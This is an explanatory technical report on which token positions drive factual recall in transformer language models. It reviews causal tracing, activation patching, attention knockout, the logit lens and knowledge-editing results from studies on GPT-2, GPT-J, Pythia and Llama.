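# Which Token Positions Control Factual Recall in Transformer Language Models

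## Token positions, attention, and how their influence is measured

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training on large amounts of text enables it to complete many factual sentences, which researchers call factual recall. For example, given "iPhone was developed by", OpenAI's GPT-2 small ranks "Apple" as the most probable next token. A prompt can also contain an answer that contradicts the one learned in training. Which answer the model gives then depends on how information moves from the prompt's tokens to the position where it makes its prediction.

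The study of which token positions control factual recall is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. The founding studies of factual recall appeared between 2022 and 2024 and used models of 117 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. Researchers still use the same few measurement methods, and the choice of method can change the finding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader technical survey of these methods.

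### A prompt with two possible answers

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts that put a model's memory in conflict with its context, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The next token could be "Apple", the memory answer, which the model learned in training, or "Google", the context answer, which is given in the prompt. Ortu and colleagues call these the factual and counterfactual tokens. They built 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false alternative.

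A token position is a token's place in the prompt, and the model keeps a separate internal vector for each position. This report uses four names for the relevant positions.

| Name | Tokens in the example |
|---|---|
| Subject position | "iPhone", in both sentences |
| Relation position | "was developed by", in both sentences |
| Attribute position | "Google" |
| Last position | the final "by" |

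The final "by" belongs to the second relation, but studies usually treat it separately because it is the only position from which the model predicts the token after the prompt. A subject can also span several tokens. GPT-2, for example, splits "Pietro Mennea" into four. Only the last of these can attend to all the others, so researchers often use "subject position" to mean the last subject token. A prompt that doesn't state an answer, such as "iPhone was developed by" on its own, has no attribute position.

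### How information gets from one position to another

The model first converts each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds two further vectors at every position:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the attention heads, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. The running total $x$ is the residual stream. This description of a transformer goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in December 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles. One can think of the stream as a prediction that accumulates layer by layer, or as a channel through which early layers pass information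 to later ones. The essay *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* points out that the two pictures are compatible.

The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out normalisation and constant terms, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, do:

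$$m_i^{l} = W_F\,\sigma\big(W_I\,(x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l})\big)$$

This formula contains only the index $i$, so the MLP at the final "by" takes only the vector at that position as input.

Attention works differently. Each layer contains several attention heads that operate side by side, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. L10H7 stands for head 7 in layer 10, with both counts starting at zero. For a reading position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every position $j$ a key vector $k_j$. Their dot product gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

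$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

$d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The mask $M_{ij}$ is zero for positions $j$ up to and including $i$ and minus infinity for later ones. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, no position can read from a later token. $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. For each reading position $i$, the weights are never negative and sum to 1, which is important for two of the methods described later.

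The head then adds up a value vector $v_j$ from each position, multiplied by the corresponding weight:

$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad v_j = W_O W_V\, x_j^{l-1}$$

In practice, software applies the attention weights before the output matrix $W_O$. McCormick (2025) finds it clearer to apply them afterwards, which gives the same result because the operations are linear. Each position's contribution to a head's output is then a vector multiplied by a single number, its attention weight.

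The attention formula is the only one with a second index $j$. Geva and colleagues conclude that only attention carries information between positions, so whatever "Google" contributes to the next token has to pass through at least one attention weight. The route can be indirect. For example, the second "iPhone" could pick up information from "Google" in an early layer, and the final "by" could pick it up from "iPhone" in a later one.

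After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is one score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The logit of "Google" minus the logit of "Apple" is positive when the model gives the context answer ("Google") a higher probability than the memory answer ("Apple").

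### Reading predictions out of intermediate layers

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early. It takes the vector at any position after any layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$\text{logits}_i^{l} = W_U\,\text{norm}(x_i^{l})$$

Researchers can then plot the scores of "Apple" and "Google" for every layer and position. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain the assumption behind the lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The final vector is the intermediate vector plus everything that later layers add, and the lens sets these additions to zero. If these additions are actually far from zero on average, the lens applies $W_U$ to a kind of vector that the matrix is never applied to in normal operation.

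Belrose and colleagues report that the lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but gives implausible readings for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token at that position. They also measured the lens's bias, which is the gap between its average predictions and the model's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

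Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer before applying the unembedding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x + b_l)$$

Here $A_l$ is a matrix (unrelated to the attention weights) and $b_l$ a vector, and training adjusts both to bring the prediction as close as possible to the final layer's. This removed most of the bias, but the predictions read from early layers are still not early versions of the final answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of those frequent-token predictions. In GPT-2 small, Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, found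 the same general pattern with both lenses, with gains of 1 to 2 points per layer at first and 5 to 6 in layers 7 to 9.

For the iPhone prompt, scores at the attribute position need careful interpretation because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. A high score for "Google" at the token "Google" in the first layers may reflect little more than the token's identity, rather than a prediction. Ortu and colleagues warn that the lens can misjudge importance in early layers.

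The lens can also miss information that is present. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a trained linear probe recovered counts from averaged internal vectors almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.997), while the unembedding matrix $W_U$ produced the correct count from the same vectors at most 23.4% of the time. The model stored the count in directions that $W_U$ barely picks up. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents a related case in which vectors steer a model towards a task although the lens cannot decode them.

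Even an accurate logit lens reading does not show whether the model uses the decoded information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore classes the method as correlational, and *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

The same projection works for a single head. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can multiply one head's output at the last position by $W_U$ and take the difference between the two answers:

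$$\Delta_{\text{head}} = (W_U\,a^{\text{head}})_{\text{Google}} - (W_U\,a^{\text{head}})_{\text{Apple}}$$

This ranks heads by how much each one pushes the output towards one answer, and Ortu and colleagues used the ranking to choose heads for their interventions. It measures only the direct path from a head to the output, so a head whose output matters because a later layer uses it can score close to zero. The final normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, so the heads' contributions add up exactly only if one holds that divisor fixed. The difference is also ambiguous, since a head with a value of −2 may have raised "Apple" by 2 or lowered "Google" by 2. Telling these cases apart requires the separate logits.

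### Causal tracing and activation patching

To find out whether the model uses an internal vector, one has to change it and observe the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this with a procedure called causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model. The clean run processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers store every internal vector. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so that the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single stored vector, at one position and one layer. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it wins back:

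$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Dividing the regained probability by the total loss, $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$, gives the share of the loss that the restoration recovers. If noise cuts a probability from 0.6 to 0.1 and restoring one vector raises it to 0.35, the share is one half. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, the practice of copying an internal vector from one run into another. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the same three runs and noise level, on a newer class of model.

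The results depend on several technical choices that can seem minor. Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied these choices one at a time in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

Zhang and Nanda first compared adding noise to the subject of a prompt with swapping it for a comparable subject, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 when they restored MLP outputs at the last subject token. With swapped subjects, the peak was no longer conspicuous. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that it never encounters in training, but they do not conclude that the noise results are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave sharper results than noise.

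They found some evidence for this in a different task. In a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Certain heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, attend from the last position to the correct name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other, whereas swapping the names preserved the attention pattern but exchanged the names' roles. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), because the noise had damaged the mechanism as well as the information about the names.

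The choice of metric affects which token position looks important. Zhang and Nanda calculated the ratio of the summed effects at the last subject token to those at the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77, so changing the metric reversed the order of the two positions.

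A second weakness of probability is that it can miss heads that work against an answer. After the names were swapped, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, no restored head could have an average effect worse than −0.03. L11H10, which lowers the score of the correct name, had an effect of −0.022 and was not detected. It was detected with the logit difference, which has no such floor. Ortu and colleagues later singled out this head and L10H7 in their study of the iPhone-type prompts.

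Many studies restore a window of neighbouring layers at once because restoring one layer has little effect, but this inflates the peaks. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers in GPT-2 XL, joint restoration gave maxima 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, and single layers showed only a weak peak. A window's effect should therefore be attributed to the whole window rather than to its middle layer.

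The results also depend on which tokens are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", most variants of the method missed at least two of the three name movers. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly all variants found all three. In the iPhone prompt, replacing "Google" with "Microsoft" traces the path of the context answer, while replacing both mentions of "iPhone" with another product traces the subject and also changes the memory answer. The two experiments may therefore identify different positions as important.

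Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by swapping tokens rather than adding noise, measuring effects with the logit difference rather than probability, and patching single layers before trying windows of layers. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and copied vectors only from clean runs into corrupted ones.

### Blocking attention before the softmax

A restored vector shows where useful information sits at a given layer. It does not show which route the information takes from there, and for that question Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout. They set the mask for a chosen pair of positions to minus infinity:

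$$M_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head in a window of layers}$$

Blocking attention from position $i$ to position $j$ in a set of layers prevents $i$ from reading from $j$ in those layers. When $i$ is the last position and $j$ runs over the subject tokens, the drop in the answer's probability measures how much the prediction depended on reading directly from the subject. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in 9 of the 48 layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J, and moved this window through the model to find the depth at which the probability dropped most.

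A large fall in probability is easier to interpret than a small one. If the probability barely changes, the information may have reached the last position before the window began, or may reach it after the window ends. It may also travel through another position that isn't blocked. Blocking one of two redundant routes may not lower the probability, even if the model normally uses both.

Blocking attention to a position also increases the weights on the others. The block comes before the softmax, which makes the remaining weights sum to 1, so each grows by a factor of $1/(1 - A_{ij})$. If the blocked position had a weight of 0.3, every other weight rises by 43%. Some of the change in the prediction can come from this reallocation rather than from the missing information. Zhang and Nanda's concern about unfamiliar internal states also applies to this kind of intervention.

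### Rescaling a weight after the softmax

Ortu and colleagues intervened at a later point. They let the softmax finish and then multiplied a single weight by a factor $\alpha$:

$$A_{ij} \leftarrow \alpha \cdot A_{ij}$$

The other weights stay the same, so setting $\alpha = 0$ deletes one connection without enlarging the rest. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 boosts the connection. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur et al., 2025), which repeated the work, calls the operation "ablation" even at factors of 5 and 50. The term can be confusing because elsewhere ablation means removal.

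An invented example shows the difference from knockout. Suppose a head at the last position of a short prompt has attention weights of 0.5 on the first token, 0.1 on the subject, 0.3 on the attribute and 0.1 on the last token itself. The attribute's value vector adds −4 to the context-minus-memory logit difference per unit of weight. In the intact model, the attribute therefore contributes 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2, which modestly favours the memory answer. The table shows how each intervention changes the weights and this contribution.

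| Intervention | First token | Subject | Attribute | Last token | Sum | Contribution from the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Knockout before the softmax | 0.714 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.143 | 1 | 0 |
| Factor 0 after the softmax | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Factor 5 after the softmax | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 | −6 |
| Factor 5 inside the softmax | 0.227 | 0.045 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 1 | −2.7 |

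Boosting changes one number in one head, which takes the contribution from −1.2 to −6. If the model as a whole had favoured the context answer by 3 before boosting, it would now favour the memory answer by 1.8, ignoring how later layers and the final normalisation alter the effect of the change.

The row of weights, however, now sums to 2.2, whereas the model's own weights always sum to 1. If the head put all its attention on the attribute, the weight would be 1 and the contribution −4, so the head could not produce −6 with the same value vector. A factor of 5 raises the weight above 1 whenever the original weight exceeds 0.2. The last line of the table applies the same fivefold increase inside the softmax, to $\exp(s_{ij})$, after which the weights are renormalised. The contribution is then only about −2.7, and the hypothetical model would still give the context answer, by a margin of 1.5.

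A successful boost shows that a connection can drive the output when amplified. Deletion or patching is a better test of the connection's influence at ordinary strength, and the size of an attention weight is an uncertain guide to causal influence. Boosting also enlarges everything in the value vector, including components unrelated to either answer, so later layers receive an unusually large vector. Dotsinski and colleagues describe the choice of heads and boosting factor as somewhat arbitrary in the original study, which based the selection largely on a qualitative reading of the per-head logit contributions.

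## Answering from memory: the subject, relation and last positions

A model given only "iPhone was developed by" must answer from its training, using some combination of the subject, relation and last positions. The main experiments on such prompts date from 2022 to 2024. Their results largely agree that the last subject token carries much of the model's information about the subject, but differ on what the relation contributes and where.

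### Two sites in causal tracing

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) completes correctly. Without noise, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered this to about 8.5%, averaged over ten noise samples per prompt. They report an average drop of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring clean vectors helped most at the last subject token in the middle layers (the "early site") and at the last position in the upper layers (the "late site").

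| What they restored | Where | Probability regained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last position | about 8 |

A single vector at the early site thus recovers just under half of the loss. The exact amount is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives a figure for this peak equivalent to about 6.5 points.

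The late site was expected because restoring the final vector at the last position always fully recovers the answer. The early site was the new finding, and Meng and colleagues investigated it by freezing the MLP outputs at the last subject token at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped recover the answer, but restoring them in higher layers still did. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between layers. A clean subject vector from an early layer therefore seems to help only if the MLPs above it can process it. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a vector that identifies the subject and add stored facts about the subject, which attention in the upper layers then copies to the last position.

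Similar patterns appear in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers plays a larger role in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The pattern is an average, and some facts do not fit it. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows" rather than "Player". For Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters in Tokyo, the word "Electric" hardly matters. In one low-confidence case, the model seems to have guessed "piano" mainly from the word "performing", which is outside the subject.

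The design also limits which positions can appear important. The noise changes only the subject's embeddings. Tokens before the subject cannot attend to it, so their vectors are the same in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them has no effect. The relation tokens' embeddings are also unchanged, and their vectors differ between the runs only after they attend to the subject. Causal tracing with a noised subject therefore locates information about the subject but does not compare the subject's importance with the relation's.

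### From subject to answer in three steps

Geva and colleagues studied how information travels during factual recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it completes with "Apple". They describe recall as a sequence in which the model enriches the subject's vector, passes the relation to the last position, and extracts the answer from the subject.

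In a process called enrichment, the last subject token's vector encodes more and more words related to the subject as it passes through the layers. For "iPod Classic" in GPT-2 XL, the logit lens yields tokens such as "Edition", "Series" and "Mini" at layer 25, and "iPod", "Bluetooth" and "Apple" at layer 35. To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention each subject, about 1,100 tokens per subject. The attributes rate is the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that are in this set. At the last subject token, it rises to nearly 50% in the upper layers, well above the rate at the other positions they measured. The subject's input embeddings account for only part of this. In GPT-2 XL, the best single token embedding had an average attributes rate of 19.3%, and the mean of the subject's embeddings had an average rate of 4.1%.

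Early MLPs do most of the enrichment. When Geva and colleagues set MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive early layers, the attributes rate at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues place this enrichment in lower layers than Meng and colleagues did. The attributes rate is a rough measure because it relies on the logit lens, and a word that appears near a subject on Wikipedia may not be a fact about it. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

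**Transfer to the last position.** Geva and colleagues then used attention knockout to stop the last position from attending to the subject tokens or the non-subject tokens. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject tokens reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

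Among the subject tokens, the last one contributes most to the prediction. The prediction usually stayed the same when the last position could read only that subject token, but its probability typically fell by 50–100% when the last position could read only an earlier one. The relation's contribution is less concentrated in particular layers. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation in a single layer made no significant difference, so the last position probably gathers this information over several layers.

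Part of these losses comes from blocking the first token of the prompt. In both models, cutting the last position off from that token lowers the probability substantially, whatever the token is. The first token belongs to the subject in "Beats Music is owned by" but to the non-subject tokens in "The headquarter of WWE is in", so blocking it inflates the losses for both groups. Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment without blocking the first token. The maximum loss from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. For the non-subject tokens, the loss across layers 5–20 of GPT-J fell from about 20% to under 5%. The separate peaks remained, but the percentages from the main experiment overstate how much the model depends on either group.

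**Extraction.** By this account, the last position holds something like a query ("owned by whom?") when it attends to the enriched subject. To find the layer at which the answer arrives, Geva and colleagues read the top token from each layer's attention output at the last position, as the logit lens does. They counted an extraction event if that token matched the model's final prediction. At least one such event occurred for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. For the MLP outputs at the last position, the rates were only 31.3% and 41%. Blocking different positions changed the rates for attention.

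| What the last position could not read | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| The last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| Non-subject tokens, except itself | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Blocking the subject impairs extraction most in both models, but blocking the other positions impairs it nearly as much. The last row shows that the last subject token and the last position alone do not restore extraction to its normal level.

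The attention heads raise the answer's rank during extraction. When the subject vector is read with the logit lens, the answer ranks about 1,000th on average, but it ranks first in the attention output. Extraction also depends on the enrichment of the subject vector. When Geva and colleagues gave the upper attention layers a subject vector from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Early vectors from the non-subject positions lowered the rate less, which suggests that these positions need little processing before the model can use them.

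Some of the knowledge appears to be stored in the attention heads. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weight matrices map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads. One head, for example, links "iPod" to "Apple".

### The case for the relation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, objected that this line of work treats the relation as little more than a way to select from what the model knows about the subject. They repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, adding noise to the relation tokens instead of the subject tokens. Restoring MLP and attention outputs had the largest effect at the last relation token. Averaged over layers, this effect was 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, compared with at most 0.06 at any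 other position. Llama 2 showed the same pattern, but the effects were tiny, with 0.06 at the last relation token and at most 0.02 elsewhere. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model processes the relation mainly at this token.

The last relation token was also the last token of the prompt, as Liu and colleagues note, so the result is hard to interpret. Whatever an MLP or attention head adds at the last position goes directly into the vector the model uses to make its prediction, so one would expect a large effect there whichever word came last. The noise also corrupts this token's own embedding. In "iPhone was developed by", restoring an output at "developed" doesn't directly repair the final "by", so small effects at the earlier relation tokens are weak evidence that recall doesn't depend on them.

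One of Liu and colleagues' examples suggests that the last relation token matters because of its position rather than its meaning. In "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", the opening words specify the relation and the final "is" adds almost nothing. Yet the average effect of restoration at such opening words was only 0.03 points in GPT-2 XL, presumably because the information about the relation has moved to the end of the prompt by the time restoration makes a difference. Prompts with several neutral tokens after the relation would separate the two explanations, because the model would no longer make its prediction at the last relation token.

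Geva and colleagues' knockout avoids part of the problem because their set of non-subject tokens left out the last position. The loss they found when they blocked those tokens shows that the last position gets useful information from them, although the first-token effect makes the amount uncertain.

Liu and colleagues also examined what the last position encodes at each layer. They compiled about 200 possible answers for each relation from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and counted how many of the logit lens's top 50 tokens were among them. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose until layer 36 and then levelled off. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the lens yields "English", "native" and "color" at layer 15, and "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit" and "Hindi" at layer 35. The position alone doesn't determine this gradual build-up, but the model should favour languages wherever it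 is about to name one, so the lists don't show whether the candidates come from stored knowledge about the relation or from ordinary prediction of a fitting word.

Liu and colleagues' editing experiment gives firmer support. Meng and colleagues had changed facts at the early site with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters one MLP weight matrix so that the vector at the last subject token produces a new answer. These edits nearly always succeed, but they often change other facts about the same subject. After a ROME edit changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL also completed "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" with "Shanghai Shenhua". When Liu and colleagues instead edited a later layer at the last relation token, the model kept "FC Barcelona". They measured how often the original answer to an unrelated question about the subject remained more probable than the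 inserted one.

| Effect of the edit in GPT-2 XL | ROME, last subject token | Liu and colleagues, last relation token |
|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the subject preserved | 41.1% | 78.5% |
| Same relation preserved for other subjects | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| Edit carries over to paraphrases | 96.4% | 71.5% |

The second figure in the right-hand column depends on an extra constraint that protects facts about other subjects. Without it, the edit left only 35.1% of those facts intact.

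The confound does not affect the reason for this trade-off. When the relation follows the subject, the vector at the last subject token is the same for every question, because it cannot depend on later tokens. An edit there therefore cannot distinguish Messi's language from his club. The vector at the end of the prompt can draw on both subject and relation, but the vectors that Liu and colleagues edited there reflect the subject fairly weakly. Prompts with the same relation but different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, compared with only 0.39 for paraphrases of the same fact. The method's success supports the view that subject and relation are combined at the last position, but it does not show that the relation tokens matter more than the subject. Editing is also, in general, an imperfect guide to where facts are located. Geva and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which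 Hase and others changed facts by editing layers other than those where causal tracing had placed them.

### Partial signals that add up

A different way of comparing subject and relation is to follow what each contributes to the answer's logit. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, did this with 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They tried to avoid prompts that a model could complete by copying a word from the subject. Their method extends the logit projection of a single head. Because a head's output is a sum over positions, its effect at the last position $N$ on the logit of any token $t$ also splits into one term per position:

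$$c_j(t) = A_{Nj}\,(W_U v_j)_t$$

$A_{Nj}$ and $v_j$ are the attention weight and the value vector, as before, and the formula leaves out the final normalisation. Adding up $c_j$ separately over the subject tokens and the relation tokens gives the subject's and the relation's contributions through each head. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if the subject's contribution to the correct answer is on average more than ten times the relation's, and a relation head if the reverse is true. They call the heads in between mixed heads and acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

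The prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" shows how the three types of head work together. L17H2, a subject head, produces "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" from the vector at "Colosseum". Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the landmark. With the Eiffel Tower in the prompt instead, the strongest relation head's top twenty tokens included "England", "France", "Germany" and "Italy". L23H22, a mixed head, adds 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the Colosseum's tokens and 0.30 from the relation tokens.

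The model ranks "Italy" first because it fits both the subject and the relation. "Albania", in second place, fits only the relation, and "Rome", in third, fits only the subject. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif, and illustrate it with a model that has to recognise multiples of six. One circuit adds 1 if a number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of six (12 scores 0.5 and 9 scores −0.5), although neither circuit tests for divisibility by six.

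Chughtai and colleagues found that subject heads often raise the scores of a subject's attributes regardless of which one the prompt asks for. With "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still raise the score of "basketball". This differs from Geva and colleagues' account, in which the last position uses the relation to pick the right attribute out of the subject vector. L17H2 does attend more strongly to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city, as that account would require, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries. The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the descriptions suggest, because Geva and colleagues' extraction test used the summed output of all the heads in a layer, and the correct answer can rank first in that sum even if no single head selects it.

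Neither subject heads nor relation heads dominate the correct answer's logit. Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of it, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, after Chughtai and colleagues excluded several components that lower it. Much like relation heads, the MLPs at the last position raise many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct path to the output and measured how much this increased the loss, which is higher when the correct token is less probable.

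| Relation | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is in the country of" | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| "plays the sport of" | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| "has the primary macronutrient of" | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

The subject heads hardly matter for sports and the relation heads hardly matter for nutrients, so any overall ranking depends on the mix of questions. The individual percentages are also rough because each relation has only 6 to 15 subjects. Like the single-head projection, the method counts only direct paths to the output.

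A head that reads only from the relation tokens can still use information about the subject, which complicates the labels. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, L26H6 reads only from the relation tokens in "plays the sport of" prompts, yet it raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had already copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport". When they tested this by blocking all attention from the relation tokens to the subject, L26H6 produced the same set of sports for every player and no longer favoured the correct one.

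Information about the subject can therefore reach the last position through the relation tokens. This also complicates the interpretation of Geva and colleagues' knockout. Blocking the last position from reading the non-subject tokens may have removed some information about the subject, and blocking it from reading the subject tokens may have missed subject information that had already moved to other positions. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more elaborate circuits of this kind.

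### Relation information in newer models

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, applied a similar decomposition to three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested how well a linear classifier can identify the relation a sentence expresses from the vectors that attention heads add just before the model names the second entity. They trained each classifier on five relations, with five examples of each, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

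Classifiers that used each head's full contribution, summed over all source tokens, reached 90–91%. Those that used only each head's contribution from the last token of the first entity, which was always the subject in this test, reached about 65%. Adding the heads together before training lowered the 65% to about 60%. The subject token supplies some information about the relation, but much of that information comes from other positions. Keeping the heads separate preserves more of it.

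The 65% may not carry over to prompts like "iPhone was developed by". Popovič and Färber first gave the model the sentence with both entities blanked out and then had it write the completed version. The words that express the relation therefore came before the subject, and the subject's vector could include information from them. This cannot happen in a short prompt that begins with the subject.

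They also traced each classifier's decision back to individual tokens. For a sentence about a bridge, the words "crosses the river" contributed strongly to the correct label "crosses", and so did "Bridge", which merely tends to occur with that relation. Such cues do not seem to cause most of the errors, since only 5–8% of the wrong predictions relied heavily on words typical of the wrongly chosen relation. Accuracy varied widely between relations. When the classifier chose among 16 relations in Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of".

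Popovič and Färber stress that their token scores explain the classifier's decision rather than the model's own computation. A 2024 study by Wang, Whyte and Xu, which Popovič and Färber summarise, provides stronger evidence that the model uses relation information at the end of the prompt. The study isolated relation information at the last token and transplanted it into other prompts.

### What "the subject position matters most" can mean

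In one sense, the claim holds for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The answer requires information specific to the subject, the model assembles most of that information at the last subject token, and preventing the last position from attending to the subject impairs recall more than preventing it from attending to the other words.

However, the subject position cannot determine the answer by itself. The prompts "iPhone was developed by" and "iPhone was released in" produce exactly the same vectors at "iPhone" in every layer, so whatever makes the model answer "Apple" to the first and a year to the second happens at later positions. In these prompts, the subject narrows the answer to facts about the iPhone, and the relation narrows it to a company or a date.

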